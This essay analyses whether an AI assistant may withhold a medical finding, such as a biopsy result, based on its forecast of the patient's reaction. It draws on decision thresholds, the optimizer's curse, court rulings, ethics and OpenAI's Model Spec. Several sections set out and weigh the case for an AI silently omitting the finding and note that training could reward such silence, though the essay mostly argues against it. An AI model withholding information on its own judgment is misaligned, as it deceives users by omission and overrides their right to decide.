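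In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it can't have changed any outcomes. So good calibration in everyday use isn't evidence that an assistant withholds information wisely. Separate forecasts for telling and not telling avoid this confusion, because researchers can then compare the 25% with the model's forecast for anxious patients who get no explanation.

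### When randomising would be unethical

For some news no committee would let chance decide whether a patient hears it. Researchers can then fall back on three kinds of evidence.

The cheapest method is to use an experiment that somebody else has already run but not yet published. Researchers give the model the design and the exact messages, record its forecasts, and then compare them with the measured treatment effects, which the model can't have memorised. Vivalt's test of economic forecasts worked in much the same way. The method only covers disclosures that an ethics committee was willing to let researchers randomise, so it leaves out the gravest news. It also can't show how a patient will react to what an assistant writes to her mid-conversation.

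Researchers can use policy changes to study reactions to more serious news, because hospitals and regions sometimes start giving patients access to their results on different dates. Suppose missed appointments rise from 8% to 11% in hospitals that have just given patients access, and from 8% to 10% in hospitals that haven't yet. The second group suggests that 2 points of the 3-point rise would have happened anyway, so the policy accounts for 1 point. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which nobody can check directly. Staff may also change their behaviour when the policy arrives, as the Swedish psychologists did when they wrote less candid notes. Researchers therefore measure the average effect of the whole policy, and can't separate the effect of reading bad news from the effects of everything else that changed.

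A third approach is to tell everyone but randomise the timing or the wording. If half of the patients get an explanation this evening and half get it tomorrow morning, comparing the groups tonight shows the effect of telling patients versus not telling them. Once everyone has been told, any difference between the groups shows the effect of a night's delay, not what would have happened to patients who never found out. Researchers can randomise the wording for as long as they like, and can test whether a phone number and a list of questions reduce missed appointments. But because every patient hears the news, this estimates the difference between two ways of telling, and Y(0), the outcome for a patient who isn't told, stays unknown.

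## How accurate a forecast must be before silence does less harm

Even with a perfectly calibrated forecast, an assistant has to decide how much risk justifies silence. If a patient's risk of reacting badly to the truth really is 18%, whether that is high enough depends on how much she gains from the truth if she copes and how much she loses if she doesn't.

### The threshold

Let B be the benefit of telling someone who copes, H the harm to someone who doesn't, and p the probability that she doesn't. Set the value of silence at zero, so that B and H both measure differences from what would happen if the assistant said nothing. On average, telling is then worth

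(1 − p)B − pH

Silence is better when this is negative, which happens when

p > B/(B + H)

If the harm is five times the benefit, the threshold is 1/6, or 16.7%.

The rule comes from medicine, where doctors often have to treat patients without knowing whether they have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's original version, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. Here silence takes the place of treatment. It spares patients who would react badly the harm of hearing the truth (H) and deprives those who would cope of the benefit (B), so B and H swap places and the formula becomes the one above.

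Any threshold implies a judgement about how bad one harm is compared with another. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20%. He therefore considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, an assistant that stays silent whenever the risk of a bad reaction exceeds 50% treats that reaction as equal in harm to withholding the truth from a patient who would have coped. An assistant that stays silent above 5% treats the reaction as 19 times as bad.

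*Decision curve analysis revisited* points out that this ratio is subjective and varies from patient to patient. If a patient thinks the harm from a bad reaction would be three times what she stands to gain, the threshold is 25%, while for a patient who puts it at ten times, the threshold is 9%. A forecast of an 18% chance of a bad reaction therefore favours telling the first patient and staying silent with the second. No improvement in forecasting would settle which ratio to use.

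The probability p also includes only the bad reactions that telling causes. If 18% of patients would panic after an explanation, 8% would panic without one, and the explanation calms nobody, then p is 10%, below the 16.7% threshold.

### A thousand pathology reports

Suppose 1,000 patients paste in reports like the one that opened this account, and 40 of them would react badly to a plain explanation. As before, the numbers are invented and the harm is five times the benefit. The base rate of 4% is far below the threshold, so an assistant that can't tell the patients apart should explain every report. The net benefit is 960B − 40 × 5B = 760B.

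To improve on this, the assistant has to pick out a group whose risk is above 16.7%. The table compares two hypothetical forecasters. Both catch 80% of the patients who would react badly, but one correctly clears 85% of the rest and the other clears 80%.

| | Clears 85% | Clears 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who would react badly | 32 | 32 |
| Flagged patients who would cope | 144 | 192 |
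| Risk among flagged patients | 18% | 14% |
| Value of telling the flagged patients | −16B | +32B |
| Total value of telling everyone else | 776B | 728B |

With the better forecaster, silence towards the 176 flagged patients raises the total from 760B to 776B, or about 2%, though it keeps 144 people uninformed to protect 32. With the worse forecaster, silence lowers the total to 728B. A difference of five percentage points in accuracy among people who would have coped therefore turns a gain of 16B into a loss of 32B.

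In general, the flagged group's risk is above the threshold only if

(share of bad reactions caught) / (share of copers wrongly flagged) > (B/H) × (1 − r)/r

where r is the base rate. For the thousand patients the right-hand side is 4.8. The first forecaster scores 80/15, or 5.3, and the second 80/20, or 4. If the base rate were 2% instead of 4%, a forecaster would need 9.8.

Few real forecasters reach that level. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and found ratios between 6.5 and 9.9. Those algorithms predict self-harm rather than reactions to news, but they learned from hospital records, which an assistant talking to a stranger for the first time doesn't have. A language model may also overstate its forecasts, as GPT-4 did in the survey experiments. If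 the true risk among flagged patients were 9% instead of 18%, telling them would clearly be better.

### Telling with support

The comparison so far has been between silence and a plain explanation. Suppose the assistant also gives the patient questions for her doctor and helps her reach someone that evening, and that this halves the risk among flagged patients to 9.1%.

| Option for a flagged patient | Risk of a bad reaction | Average value |
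|---|---|---|
| Silence | | 0 |
| Plain telling | 18.2% | −0.09B |
| Telling with support | 9.1% | +0.45B |

Silence now does far more harm than telling the truth. Support would need to prevent only 3 of the 32 bad reactions, not half of them, for silence to be the more harmful choice.

The 18% forecast was about a plain explanation, so it can't justify silence unless every other acceptable way of telling the patient would also be worse than saying nothing. If support works equally well for everyone and has no downside, the assistant should give it to all 1,000 patients, which is worth 880B, and the forecast has no use. The forecast becomes useful when support is scarce. For example, a clinic that can make only 176 phone calls that evening should probably call the flagged patients first.

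It is uncertain whether support halves the risk. In the 2023 survey by Steitz and colleagues, patients who had heard the reason for their test beforehand had 0.70 times the odds of greater worry, but the 99% confidence interval ran from 0.31 to 1.59. If that factor applied to the flagged patients, telling them with support would be worth +0.19B, with +0.61B at the low end of the interval and −0.57B at the high end. The survey measured worry rather than missed appointments, and explaining why a doctor ordered a test is a weak form of support.

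Ross, Salmi and Lin (2026) make the same objection in *Don't Worry, We'll Call You*, noting that the survey question covered everything from a thorough conversation to a passing remark. They distinguish the distress of serious news, which nobody can prevent, from the distress of not knowing what a phrase means or when anyone will call. For the second kind, they propose a short conversation when the doctor orders the test. The doctor warns the patient that she may see the result first, tells her she can look or wait, and points her to a reliable source. The doctor then describes the best and worst cases, explains how the clinic would contact her in each, and invites questions. Ross and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether this helps.

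An assistant that sees the report only after its release is too late for that conversation, but it can still explain the phrase and help the patient find the clinic's number. It can't promise that anyone will call her, which may matter because many patients seem to want a person involved. In the genetics survey by Bell and colleagues, 61 people first saw their result without a professional, and 69% of them would choose to have one involved next time.

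### What silence costs

Setting silence at zero made the arithmetic simple, but silence has costs of its own. If they average C per patient, the threshold rises to

(B + C)/(B + H)

For the flagged patients, silence did only 0.09B less harm than plain telling, so an extra 0.1B of harm from silence is enough to make telling the less harmful choice, even without support.

One such harm is the loss of trust when a patient later discovers the silence. She will probably learn the diagnosis at her appointment, and she can then reread the conversation and see that the assistant had the report. If half of patients work this out and each loses trust worth 0.4B, silence does 0.2B of harm on average and the threshold rises to 20%.

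Good intentions may not soften her reaction. Chicago Booth's *When lying helps, and when it hurts* describes seven studies by Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg of lies that people tell because they assume the listener is better off not knowing the truth. The deceived people tended to resent the lie, and often thought the liar had misjudged what they wanted. In one study, half of the liars explained that they had lied for the other person's good, but this made no difference to how unhappy or sceptical the deceived people were. Silence may cause less resentment than a lie, although silence in answer to a direct question comes close to one.

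Even making the forecast could reduce trust. In *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy*, Jensen, Levine and colleagues (2023) found that people trusted speakers who simply told the truth more than speakers who first looked into how the truth would affect the listener. They attribute this to the fact that someone who checks seems open to lying and might end up telling a harmful lie. The preference weakened when people could be certain that checking would not lead to a harmful lie. An assistant might therefore avoid most of this loss of trust if it used its forecast only to choose its wording and users knew it would never withhold the main finding. This is a guess, because the experiments were about human speakers.

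Jensen and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people judged whether lying or honesty was more ethical. 67% favoured lying when the truth would hurt immediately and had no later use, but 89% favoured honesty when it would hurt but was useful. A biopsy result may hurt, but it is useful because the patient who knows it can bring her sister to the appointment, ask about a second opinion or decide not to start a new job next week.

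Patients who react badly to the truth can also make better decisions because of it, so H should be their net loss. Suppose half of them are terrified for a few days but still gain 2B from better decisions. The average H then falls from 5B to 4B, and the threshold rises from 16.7% to 20%.

An assistant that stays silent tonight can still explain the report tomorrow, but it can't take back an explanation it has already given. This favours waiting if something useful will happen in the meantime, such as a call from the doctor. Otherwise, the patient gets the same news after an extra day of worrying. *Communicating blood test results in primary care*, a systematic review, found that patients associated delays with frustration, anxiety and avoidance. But some patients, including some with cancer, would have preferred a delay to seeing a result and then waiting anxiously to discuss it.

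### People who would rather not know

For some people, B is zero or negative. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced on condition that he not be told his result for a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. If a patient feels the same way about her biopsy, telling her is worse than silence even if she would take the news calmly.

This wish is common. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova et al., 2025) combined 92 studies and 6 datasets, with 564,497 participants from 25 countries. About 30% avoided medical information or were likely to. The rate was 24% for diabetes, 29% for cancer and 32% for HIV, and was highest for two incurable brain diseases, Huntington's (40%) and Alzheimer's (41%). People may be more reluctant to learn of diseases that nobody can cure, but the Alzheimer's estimate comes from three studies and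 plausibly ranges from 2% to 81%.

The 29% does not apply directly to the patient with the biopsy report, because the studies counted people who refused tests, stayed away from doctors or failed to return for results. She has opened her report and asked what it means. Patients who already look at their results online rarely want to wait. In the Vanderbilt survey by Suresh and colleagues, 88.3% planned to view their next results immediately, 5.6% planned to wait for a clinician and 6.1% were unsure.

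An assistant would also struggle to guess who would rather not know. Offer and colleagues found no reliable link between avoiding information and gender, race or ethnicity. People were more likely to avoid information if they expected stigma (a correlation of 0.36), felt overloaded with information (0.26) or had little trust in the medical system (−0.25 between trust and avoidance). Anxiety had a correlation of only 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in avoidance, so a user's fear is a poor reason to assume that she doesn't want to know.

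Asking a patient whether she wants to know would be more reliable than guessing. Yet according to *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*, only about a third of American patients in 2024 said they had a choice about how they would receive their results. Some Dutch patients can choose how long their results are delayed. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* cites a study in which most of these patients chose one day, and interviews in which some said they later shortened the delay to have more time to prepare for appointments. If an assistant withholds something because it predicts a patient would prefer not to know, she should be able to reverse that decision as easily.

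### Why the most alarming forecast is usually too high

The 18% in the worked example is the share of flagged patients who would actually react badly. During a conversation, an assistant has only its own forecasts, and if it acts on the most alarming one, that forecast will tend to be too high.

Suppose an AI considers three ways that telling a patient the truth might go wrong: she might panic, miss her appointment or stop taking her medicine. Each has a true probability of 8%, and each forecast is right on average but has random errors with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The highest of the three forecasts will usually be too high, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, calculate that with three equally good options the chosen estimate overstates the truth by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The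 highest forecast will therefore average about 12%.

The more harms the assistant imagines, the more its most alarming forecast overstates the risk. A model that can list 30 possible harms in a second is especially prone to this error. With 30 options, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the overstatement is about 2 standard deviations. The most alarming forecast would then average 17%, just above the threshold, although no single harm has a probability above 8%.

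The problem shrinks when one option really is better than the others. Smith and Winkler found that the overstatement falls to 0.54 standard deviations when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.21 when they are two apart. They originally published 0.22 and 0.05, but corrected the figures after a reader noticed a mistake in their simulation.

Acting only on forecasts above a threshold has a similar effect, even when there is only one harm to consider. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates how much estimates overstate the truth when people keep only those that pass a threshold. If the true value is one standard deviation below the threshold, the estimates that pass are too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. Suppose every patient has a 10% risk, the forecasts have a standard deviation of 6.7 points, and the threshold is 16.7%. About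 16% of patients will get a forecast above the threshold, and those forecasts will average 20%. Anyone who looked only at the patients the assistant kept in ignorance would see alarming forecasts that seemed to justify its silence.

The usual remedy is to move each forecast towards the average for similar patients, and further when forecasts are noisier. If patients' true risks average 10% and vary as much as the forecasting errors do, the assistant should move each forecast halfway to the average. A forecast of 20% becomes 15%, which is below the threshold, so the assistant should explain the report.

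Good calibration in ordinary cases doesn't remove the danger. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which the model is accurate and calibrated and the data are randomised, yet none of the chosen option's predicted benefit is real. The model is accurate where it has plenty of data, but the decision-maker picks the option that looks best, and in the example that option is one with little data and large errors. An assistant may likewise make its most extreme forecasts for unusual patients, about whom it knows least. The same bias can also make telling the patient look better than it is, as in the earlier example of an assistant choosing among ten wordings.

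### The strongest case for silence

Silence is easiest to defend when the possible harm is severe and irreversible, the forecaster can reliably distinguish patients who would be harmed from those who wouldn't, and the patient loses little by waiting. For example, a man who recently left hospital after harming himself might be alone at eleven at night when he asks an assistant to explain his biopsy report, with his doctor due to call at nine the next morning. The risk of suicide can outweigh the benefit of ten hours' notice even if the probability is tiny. If suicide is 10,000 times as harmful as the notice is beneficial, which is hardly an exaggeration, silence does less harm once the probability that the explanation leads to suicide exceeds 0.01%.

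For most patients, the risk that a night's delay could prevent is probably far below even that. *Risk of Suicide After Cancer Diagnosis in England* reports that suicide was 2.74 times as common as expected in the first six months after a diagnosis, or 1.77 extra deaths per 10,000 person-years. That is about 0.009% of patients over the six months. *Suicide risk following a new cancer diagnosis among Veterans* found a larger difference among American veterans, with 128.3 suicides per 100,000 person-years in the first three months after diagnosis, compared with 39.4 among veterans without cancer. The difference comes to about 0.02% over the three months. Some of these extra deaths have causes other than hearing the news. Almost all of these patients would hear it from a doctor anyway, so an assistant's silence could prevent only deaths that depended on hearing it a few hours early and alone.

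The man's history makes his risk much higher. Spittal and colleagues calculated how a fairly good algorithm, with a ratio of 10, would perform in different groups. In the general population, where about 0.01% of people die by suicide in a year, only 0.1% of those it flagged would do so. Among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, where the yearly rate is 2%, 17% of those flagged would. If a thousandth of that 17% risk depended on his learning the result tonight from a machine, that part would be 0.017%, and waiting until nine would be better than a plain explanation.

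That thousandth is a guess, and no practical trial could measure it. If support tonight halved the risk, to 0.0085%, telling him would again be the slightly better choice. Spittal and colleagues conclude that such algorithms are too inaccurate to decide who gets help, and recommend assessing and arranging aftercare for every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm. An assistant could follow the same approach by asking how he is, helping him reach a crisis line or a friend, and offering him the choice of hearing the result now or from his doctor at nine. These steps would be worth taking whatever the forecast, and they don't require hiding from him that there is something to discuss.

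## Whether a model's own forecast should ever permit withholding

For the man who asked about his biopsy at eleven at night, the calculation slightly favoured waiting for his doctor's call. But the assistant would have supplied almost every number in it and then acted on the result, perhaps without telling anyone. Someone could accept the calculation and still think an assistant should not make this decision alone.

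Some people would let an assistant stay silent whenever it expects silence to do less harm than telling. An assistant that gives an explanation it expects to do more harm than good is choosing what it expects to be the worse outcome for the person it is meant to help. Most people already accept forecasts as a reason to choose gentler words or a better moment, so it seems arbitrary never to let a forecast decide whether to tell someone at all.

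Others think that an assistant may never withhold an answer from someone who has asked for it. They argue that a patient who asks what her medical report means has already decided that she wants to know, and that the decision is hers because the report is about her own body. A forecast that she will regret asking is evidence about how she will feel, but it doesn't give anyone else the right to decide for her.

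Withholding also affects people with good news. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 patients ask about their reports and 100 of the reports point to cancer. If the assistant always mentions such a finding, patients can trust a reply that doesn't mention cancer. Now suppose it silently leaves the finding out for 20 of those 100 patients because it expects them to panic. About 2% of the 920 patients whose replies don't mention cancer then have a report that points to it. Once patients know about the policy, none of the 900 with good news can be sure that they aren't among the 20.

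A third group would allow withholding only under outside checks. They accept that silence is sometimes kinder but don't trust the assistant to judge when. Their main disagreement with people who would simply weigh the harms is over who should do the weighing. They also disagree with people who think every question deserves an answer, over whether "your doctor will explain this at nine tomorrow" is an acceptable reply.

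### Therapeutic privilege

Doctors have faced the same choice for much longer. Under a doctrine called therapeutic privilege, courts have allowed them, within limits, to withhold information when disclosure itself would harm the patient.

The leading American case is Canterbury v. Spence, decided by a federal appeals court in 1972. The surgeon William Spence had operated on 19-year-old Jerry Canterbury for back pain without telling him about the risk of paralysis, which Spence put at about 1%. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the next day and became partly paralysed. Spence defended his silence with a reaction forecast, saying that mentioning the risk might frighten patients away from surgery they needed and might cause psychological reactions that would stop the operation from succeeding.

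The court held that doctors must disclose the risks that a reasonable patient would consider important when deciding on treatment. It made an exception for cases where the information would leave the patient too ill or distraught to decide rationally, or would damage the patient's treatment or mental health. But the judges warned that without tight limits the exception could "devour the disclosure rule itself". A doctor could not stay silent merely because the patient might refuse treatment the doctor thought necessary.

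The UK Supreme Court took a similar position in Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board in 2015. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Her obstetrician didn't tell her that diabetic mothers face a 9 to 10% risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck during birth. The obstetrician considered the risk of serious injury to the baby very small, and expected that most women who heard about the problem would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

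The court ruled for Montgomery. It accepted that a doctor may withhold information that the doctor reasonably believes would be "seriously detrimental to the patient's health", but said that doctors may not use this exception to prevent a patient from making an informed choice they disagree with. The obstetrician's forecast was probably right about Montgomery, since the court found that she would have chosen a caesarean, but that did not justify keeping the choice from her.

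These rulings bear on the prediction that a patient will panic and miss her appointment. The American exception might apply if she would be too terrified to think, but if she would understand the report and decide not to go, neither court would accept that as a reason to withhold it. A forecast of a 10% risk of a missed appointment doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### Which harms count under the US rule on records

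American regulators set stricter limits on withholding test results than the courts had set on withholding the risks of treatment. The rule that gives patients immediate access to their records has a preventing-harm exception, which lets a hospital delay or withhold information only if it reasonably believes that doing so will substantially reduce a risk of harm. The hospital may hold back no more than necessary. A licensed professional who has treated the patient must judge her individual risk, unless the risk comes from faulty data. The patient can ask for a review of that judgement.

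When a patient requests her own results, only danger to life or physical safety, hers or someone else's, can justify withholding them. Even severe distress is not enough. Regulators set a lower standard, "substantial harm", which can include emotional harm, for information about another person in her record and for requests from someone acting on her behalf. Hospitals can't avoid judging each case by delaying everyone's results. *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals* notes that the US health department has indicated that broad delays probably break the rule, even if no clinician has yet seen the result.

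The danger must also be reasonably likely, which rules out some cases that the threshold calculation would allow. In the example of the man at eleven at night, silence did less harm than a plain explanation because of an estimated 0.017% chance that the explanation would lead to his death, which is too small to count as reasonably likely. Regulators may have been right to exclude such cases even if the calculation was sound, because someone who wanted to stay silent could easily imagine so small a risk for almost any patient.

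The rule applies to healthcare providers, certain makers of medical record software and the networks that exchange records. It does not normally apply to a general assistant when a patient pastes in a report she already has. The comparison is still useful because the regulators had to decide which forecasts of harm were serious enough to justify delaying the truth, and they rejected the most common one.

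### Buchanan, Bok and limited paternalism

The philosopher Allen Buchanan challenged the reasoning behind such exceptions in *Medical Paternalism* (1978). Doctors who kept a grave diagnosis from a patient typically argued that they had a duty to prevent harm and that the truth would harm her. Buchanan pointed out that this argument justifies silence only if telling her would do more harm than not telling her. The doctor therefore has to compare both outcomes, including everything she might have done with the knowledge.

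Buchanan argued that doctors seldom have the evidence for this comparison. They would need to know a great deal about the patient's family, plans and beliefs, and medical training doesn't teach them how the patient would want to spend her last year. Buchanan thought even a sound prediction of suicide would not be enough, because the doctor would also have to decide that the patient was wrong to prefer death, which is a moral judgement rather than a medical one.

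Defenders of limited paternalism reasonably reply that a person in the first hours of shock may do something she would reject a week later, so preventing it can protect her own values and not just the doctor's. The philosopher Joel Feinberg and others distinguish stopping someone's considered choice from stopping an act she hasn't really chosen. This distinction supports a short delay while the shock is likely to be dangerous, but not keeping the diagnosis from her permanently, since she can't make a considered choice about something she doesn't know.

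Another reply is based on what people would agree to beforehand. Gerald Dworkin, who also wrote about paternalism in the 1970s, used the example of Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while he listened to the Sirens. Dworkin thought sensible people would accept some limits on their freedom for similar reasons, but would put a heavy burden of proof on whoever imposed them. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set comparable conditions for overriding a patient's wishes. The harm must be serious and preventable, the intervention must be likely to prevent it, its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, and there must be no less restrictive option. If an assistant could explain the report with support, withholding it would usually fail the last condition.

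Sissela Bok's *Lying*, also from 1978, offers a test for such exceptions. Bok says people who want to deceive someone should first look for honest alternatives, then ask whether they could publicly defend the deception to reasonable people, including those who might be deceived. Bok thought that people who judge their own lies in private tend to exaggerate the lies' benefits and overlook the damage to trust.

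Bok was writing mainly about lies, but the test also separates open withholding from silent omission. A hospital could tell every patient that its assistant leaves biopsy findings for their doctor to explain, and will say when it is doing so. It could hardly announce that the assistant hides cancer from patients who seem likely to panic. An anxious patient who knew this would have reason to fear cancer after a bland reply, even if her result was fine.

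A defender could answer that people sometimes accept a public policy of concealment without knowing when it will be used, as office workers do with unannounced fire drills. But a drill doesn't make the real alarm much less useful, and workers soon learn that it was a drill. Silent omission makes good news less reliable, and the patient may not learn of the omission until she needs the information.

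### What OpenAI asks of its models

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, treats it as "lying by omission" if a model deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth (OpenAI, 2025). A finding of probable cancer would clearly change that understanding for someone who asks what her biopsy report means.

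The same version forbids white lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. OpenAI rejects the reply "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" because it is a lie meant to reduce his anxiety. It recommends saying that nobody can predict her response and offering help with rebuilding trust. So a model may adjust its tone to his anxiety, but not what it presents as true.

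There are exceptions for hazardous and confidential information. If someone is probing for confirmation that a mixture of chemicals makes a weapon, or for instructions explicitly marked confidential, and a straightforward answer would reveal it, the model should answer as if it didn't know. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. giving a good answer
2. refusing to answer
3. lying by omission
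4. lying outright
5. revealing confidential information

Neither exception depends on how upset the listener will be. The ranking also puts an open refusal above a silent omission, so a model that won't explain a biopsy finding should say so instead of explaining only the routine parts.

Honesty is still only a default, and users and developers can override it only with explicit instructions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) says this keeps any change visible. A model therefore can't infer permission to withhold from a user's frightened tone, but a hospital could instruct it not to discuss cancer, and the patient might never see that instruction. In another of the 2025 examples, a developer tells a chatbot not to reveal which model it is built on, and OpenAI approves of the chatbot telling a user that it isn't sure. An explicit instruction makes the developer responsible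 for the concealment, which is a kind of outside check, but it doesn't make the concealment visible to the person affected.

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*). In October 2026, it reorganised the whole document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

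The new version also has a passage about predicting what users want, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Under this passage, the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or to more time to think, and raise those considerations when appropriate. But it should not treat even a confident guess about where that thinking would lead as "a decision the user has already made". According to the passage, a model that privately decides what someone really wants risks paternalism.

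By the same reasoning, a forecast that a patient would rather not know is a good reason to ask her, but it can't replace her answer. The passage doesn't settle what the model should do when it expects serious harm and has no time to ask. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. The rules also don't show how models behave in practice. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the rules.

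### Models that aim at well-being

A model trained to please people in the moment may avoid unwelcome truths, so some researchers want to train for longer-term benefit instead. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI companies should offer at least one opt-in mode designed for users' long-term well-being. They compare it to a mentor or therapist whom people trust because she will tell them things they don't want to hear. Users could choose whether the model simply carries out requests, thinks problems through with them, or challenges them.

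On this view, an unpleasant first evening matters little if the patient is better off a month later. But the same aim could lead a model to withhold more. One of the training methods that Anderson and colleagues suggest uses a model to predict how a conversation will eventually turn out, which includes forecasting the person's reaction, and rewards the assistant accordingly. If the predicted outcome is regret, the assistant could score well by staying silent, because people can't regret a choice they never knew they had. Anderson and colleagues also include accurate beliefs among the outcomes that matter, and a developer would need to measure those too, to avoid rewarding the assistant for leaving people ignorant.

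In response to the charge of paternalism, they argue that users choose the mode, can see a brief reason whenever the model pushes back, and can override it or turn the mode off. They admit that some paternalism remains, because companies can steer people through defaults, labels and the way they present the options.

This answer works well when a model disagrees with its user, because she can see the disagreement and ignore it. It also works for an open delay, which she can cut short by asking again. It doesn't work for silent omission, because she can't override a decision she doesn't know the model has made. Choosing a mode called "coach" doesn't show that she agreed to silent omission.

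### What changes when the forecaster is an AI

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake, so their errors don't cancel out the way different doctors' errors partly do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 doctors each misjudge the risk of a bad reaction by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Some are too pessimistic and others too optimistic, so their average error will typically be about 10/√1,000, or 0.3 points. If they all rely on one model that overstates the risk by 10 points, the average error is 10 points. Even the better of the two forecasters in the earlier example, which wrongly flagged 144 patients in 1,000, would keep 144,000 people uninformed if it were used for a million patients.

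A patient who suspects that one doctor is being evasive can also ask another, but a second conversation with the same assistant may produce the same evasion. However, a developer who finds the error can fix it for everyone at once, which is much harder with 1,000 doctors. Someone has to notice the error first, and silent omission makes that less likely.

An assistant also tends to know less about the patient than her own doctor does. OpenAI acknowledges that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation" or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. The woman who pastes in a biopsy report may be a nurse, may have her sister beside her, or may have known about the cancer for a week and want help with one word. A doctor can be wrong about these things too, but can usually find out more before deciding. An assistant can usually do the same by asking her.

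A family doctor who decides not to mention something on Monday can bring it up on Thursday. A general AI assistant often can't contact the patient again, so the delay becomes permanent if she doesn't return. Even if it remembers the conversation, it may not know whether her doctor ever called. Doctors also forget to follow up, but hospitals can assign someone to check.

The most serious difference may be that the assistant judges its own reason for withholding. A doctor who relies on therapeutic privilege may have to defend the decision in court, with other doctors giving evidence. An assistant can forecast the harm, decide that the forecast justifies silence, and never explain the decision to anyone. If its training has taught it to avoid displeasing people, all three steps may be biased toward withholding.

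Asking the model to check its own moral reasoning may not help much. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether models applied an ethical theory consistently. They told three models to reason as a follower of one theory, then gave them several versions of the same moral scenario, including some in which truth conflicted with consequences. They translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. The answers contradicted each other in almost none to 78% of pairs, depending on the theory and the scenario.

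The models were small, and each scenario gave only three pairs of answers to compare, so some of the rates may rest on few comparisons. The versions also stressed slightly different moral tensions, which could justify some of the differences. Larger models may be more consistent. But the result shows how a model could justify withholding information without inventing any facts. If it approves of withholding under one description of a case and rejects it under another, what the patient learns will depend on which description it uses.

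### Would better forecasts settle the matter?

A defender of withholding could reply that most of these problems are temporary. A doctor may give a few hundred people serious news in a career and learn little about what happened to them, whereas a model could learn from the outcomes of millions of conversations. Researchers could test the model in trials that no individual doctor could run, and dread of the conversation would not distort its forecasts. Models already predict the average effects of survey messages about as well as pooled human forecasts. If one eventually predicts individual reactions better than any doctor, ignoring its forecasts could harm patients.

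That would answer much of Buchanan's complaint about evidence, but not the objection that the decision belongs to the patient. Montgomery's obstetrician was probably right about what Montgomery would choose, and a more accurate forecast would only have given the obstetrician better reason to expect a choice she wanted to prevent. An accurate forecast also can't show how many days of fear are worth enduring for an early chance to plan. OpenAI similarly says of its own models that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values.

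Better forecasts would also improve the alternatives to withholding. A model that could predict which patients would panic might also predict which wording would calm them, or who would need a phone call that evening. As forecasts improved, withholding might therefore be the best option less often.

A forecast might still justify withholding in some cases. A perfect forecaster might know that a man will kill himself if he hears his diagnosis tonight, whatever the wording and whoever is with him, but will cope if he hears it tomorrow. Most people would want the forecaster to wait, even if the man has asked. This is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks an assistant must always answer a question. But the example assumes knowledge of both possible futures, which nobody could confirm for one person. A rule for real assistants has to cover everyone they would wrongly judge to be in his position.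 According to the figures from Spittal and colleagues, that would be almost everyone an algorithm flagged in the general population.

Accuracy matters most once the patient has delegated the decision. If she says, "Use your judgement about when to tell me," she will want that judgement to be good, and relying on a well-tested model might be sensible. If she hasn't given permission, a more accurate forecast makes a harmful mistake less likely but gives the assistant no more authority to withhold the truth.

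### Conditions for a limited permission

People who favour outside checks have proposed several conditions, many borrowed from medicine. Here is how they would apply if the patient with the pathology report asked a general assistant, and if she asked one run by her hospital that had recorded her preferences before the biopsy.

| Condition | General assistant | Hospital assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Validated forecasts | No test on patients like her | Possible for common reactions, if the hospital runs a trial |
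| Serious harm | Panic doesn't qualify | Panic doesn't qualify, but a clinician who knows her could identify a danger to life |
| Delay in place of denial | Can't arrange for anyone to explain | Can book a call for the next morning |
| Admitting that something is held back | Possible, but may reveal the bad news | Possible without revealing it, if the hospital holds back good results too |
| A record open to review | Depends on the developer | Can go in her medical file |
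| Prior consent | None | She can choose before the result exists |

Validation has to cover every reply the assistant could give, including both supportive and blunt explanations. The hospital would also have to keep testing, because a new version of the model might be more pessimistic.

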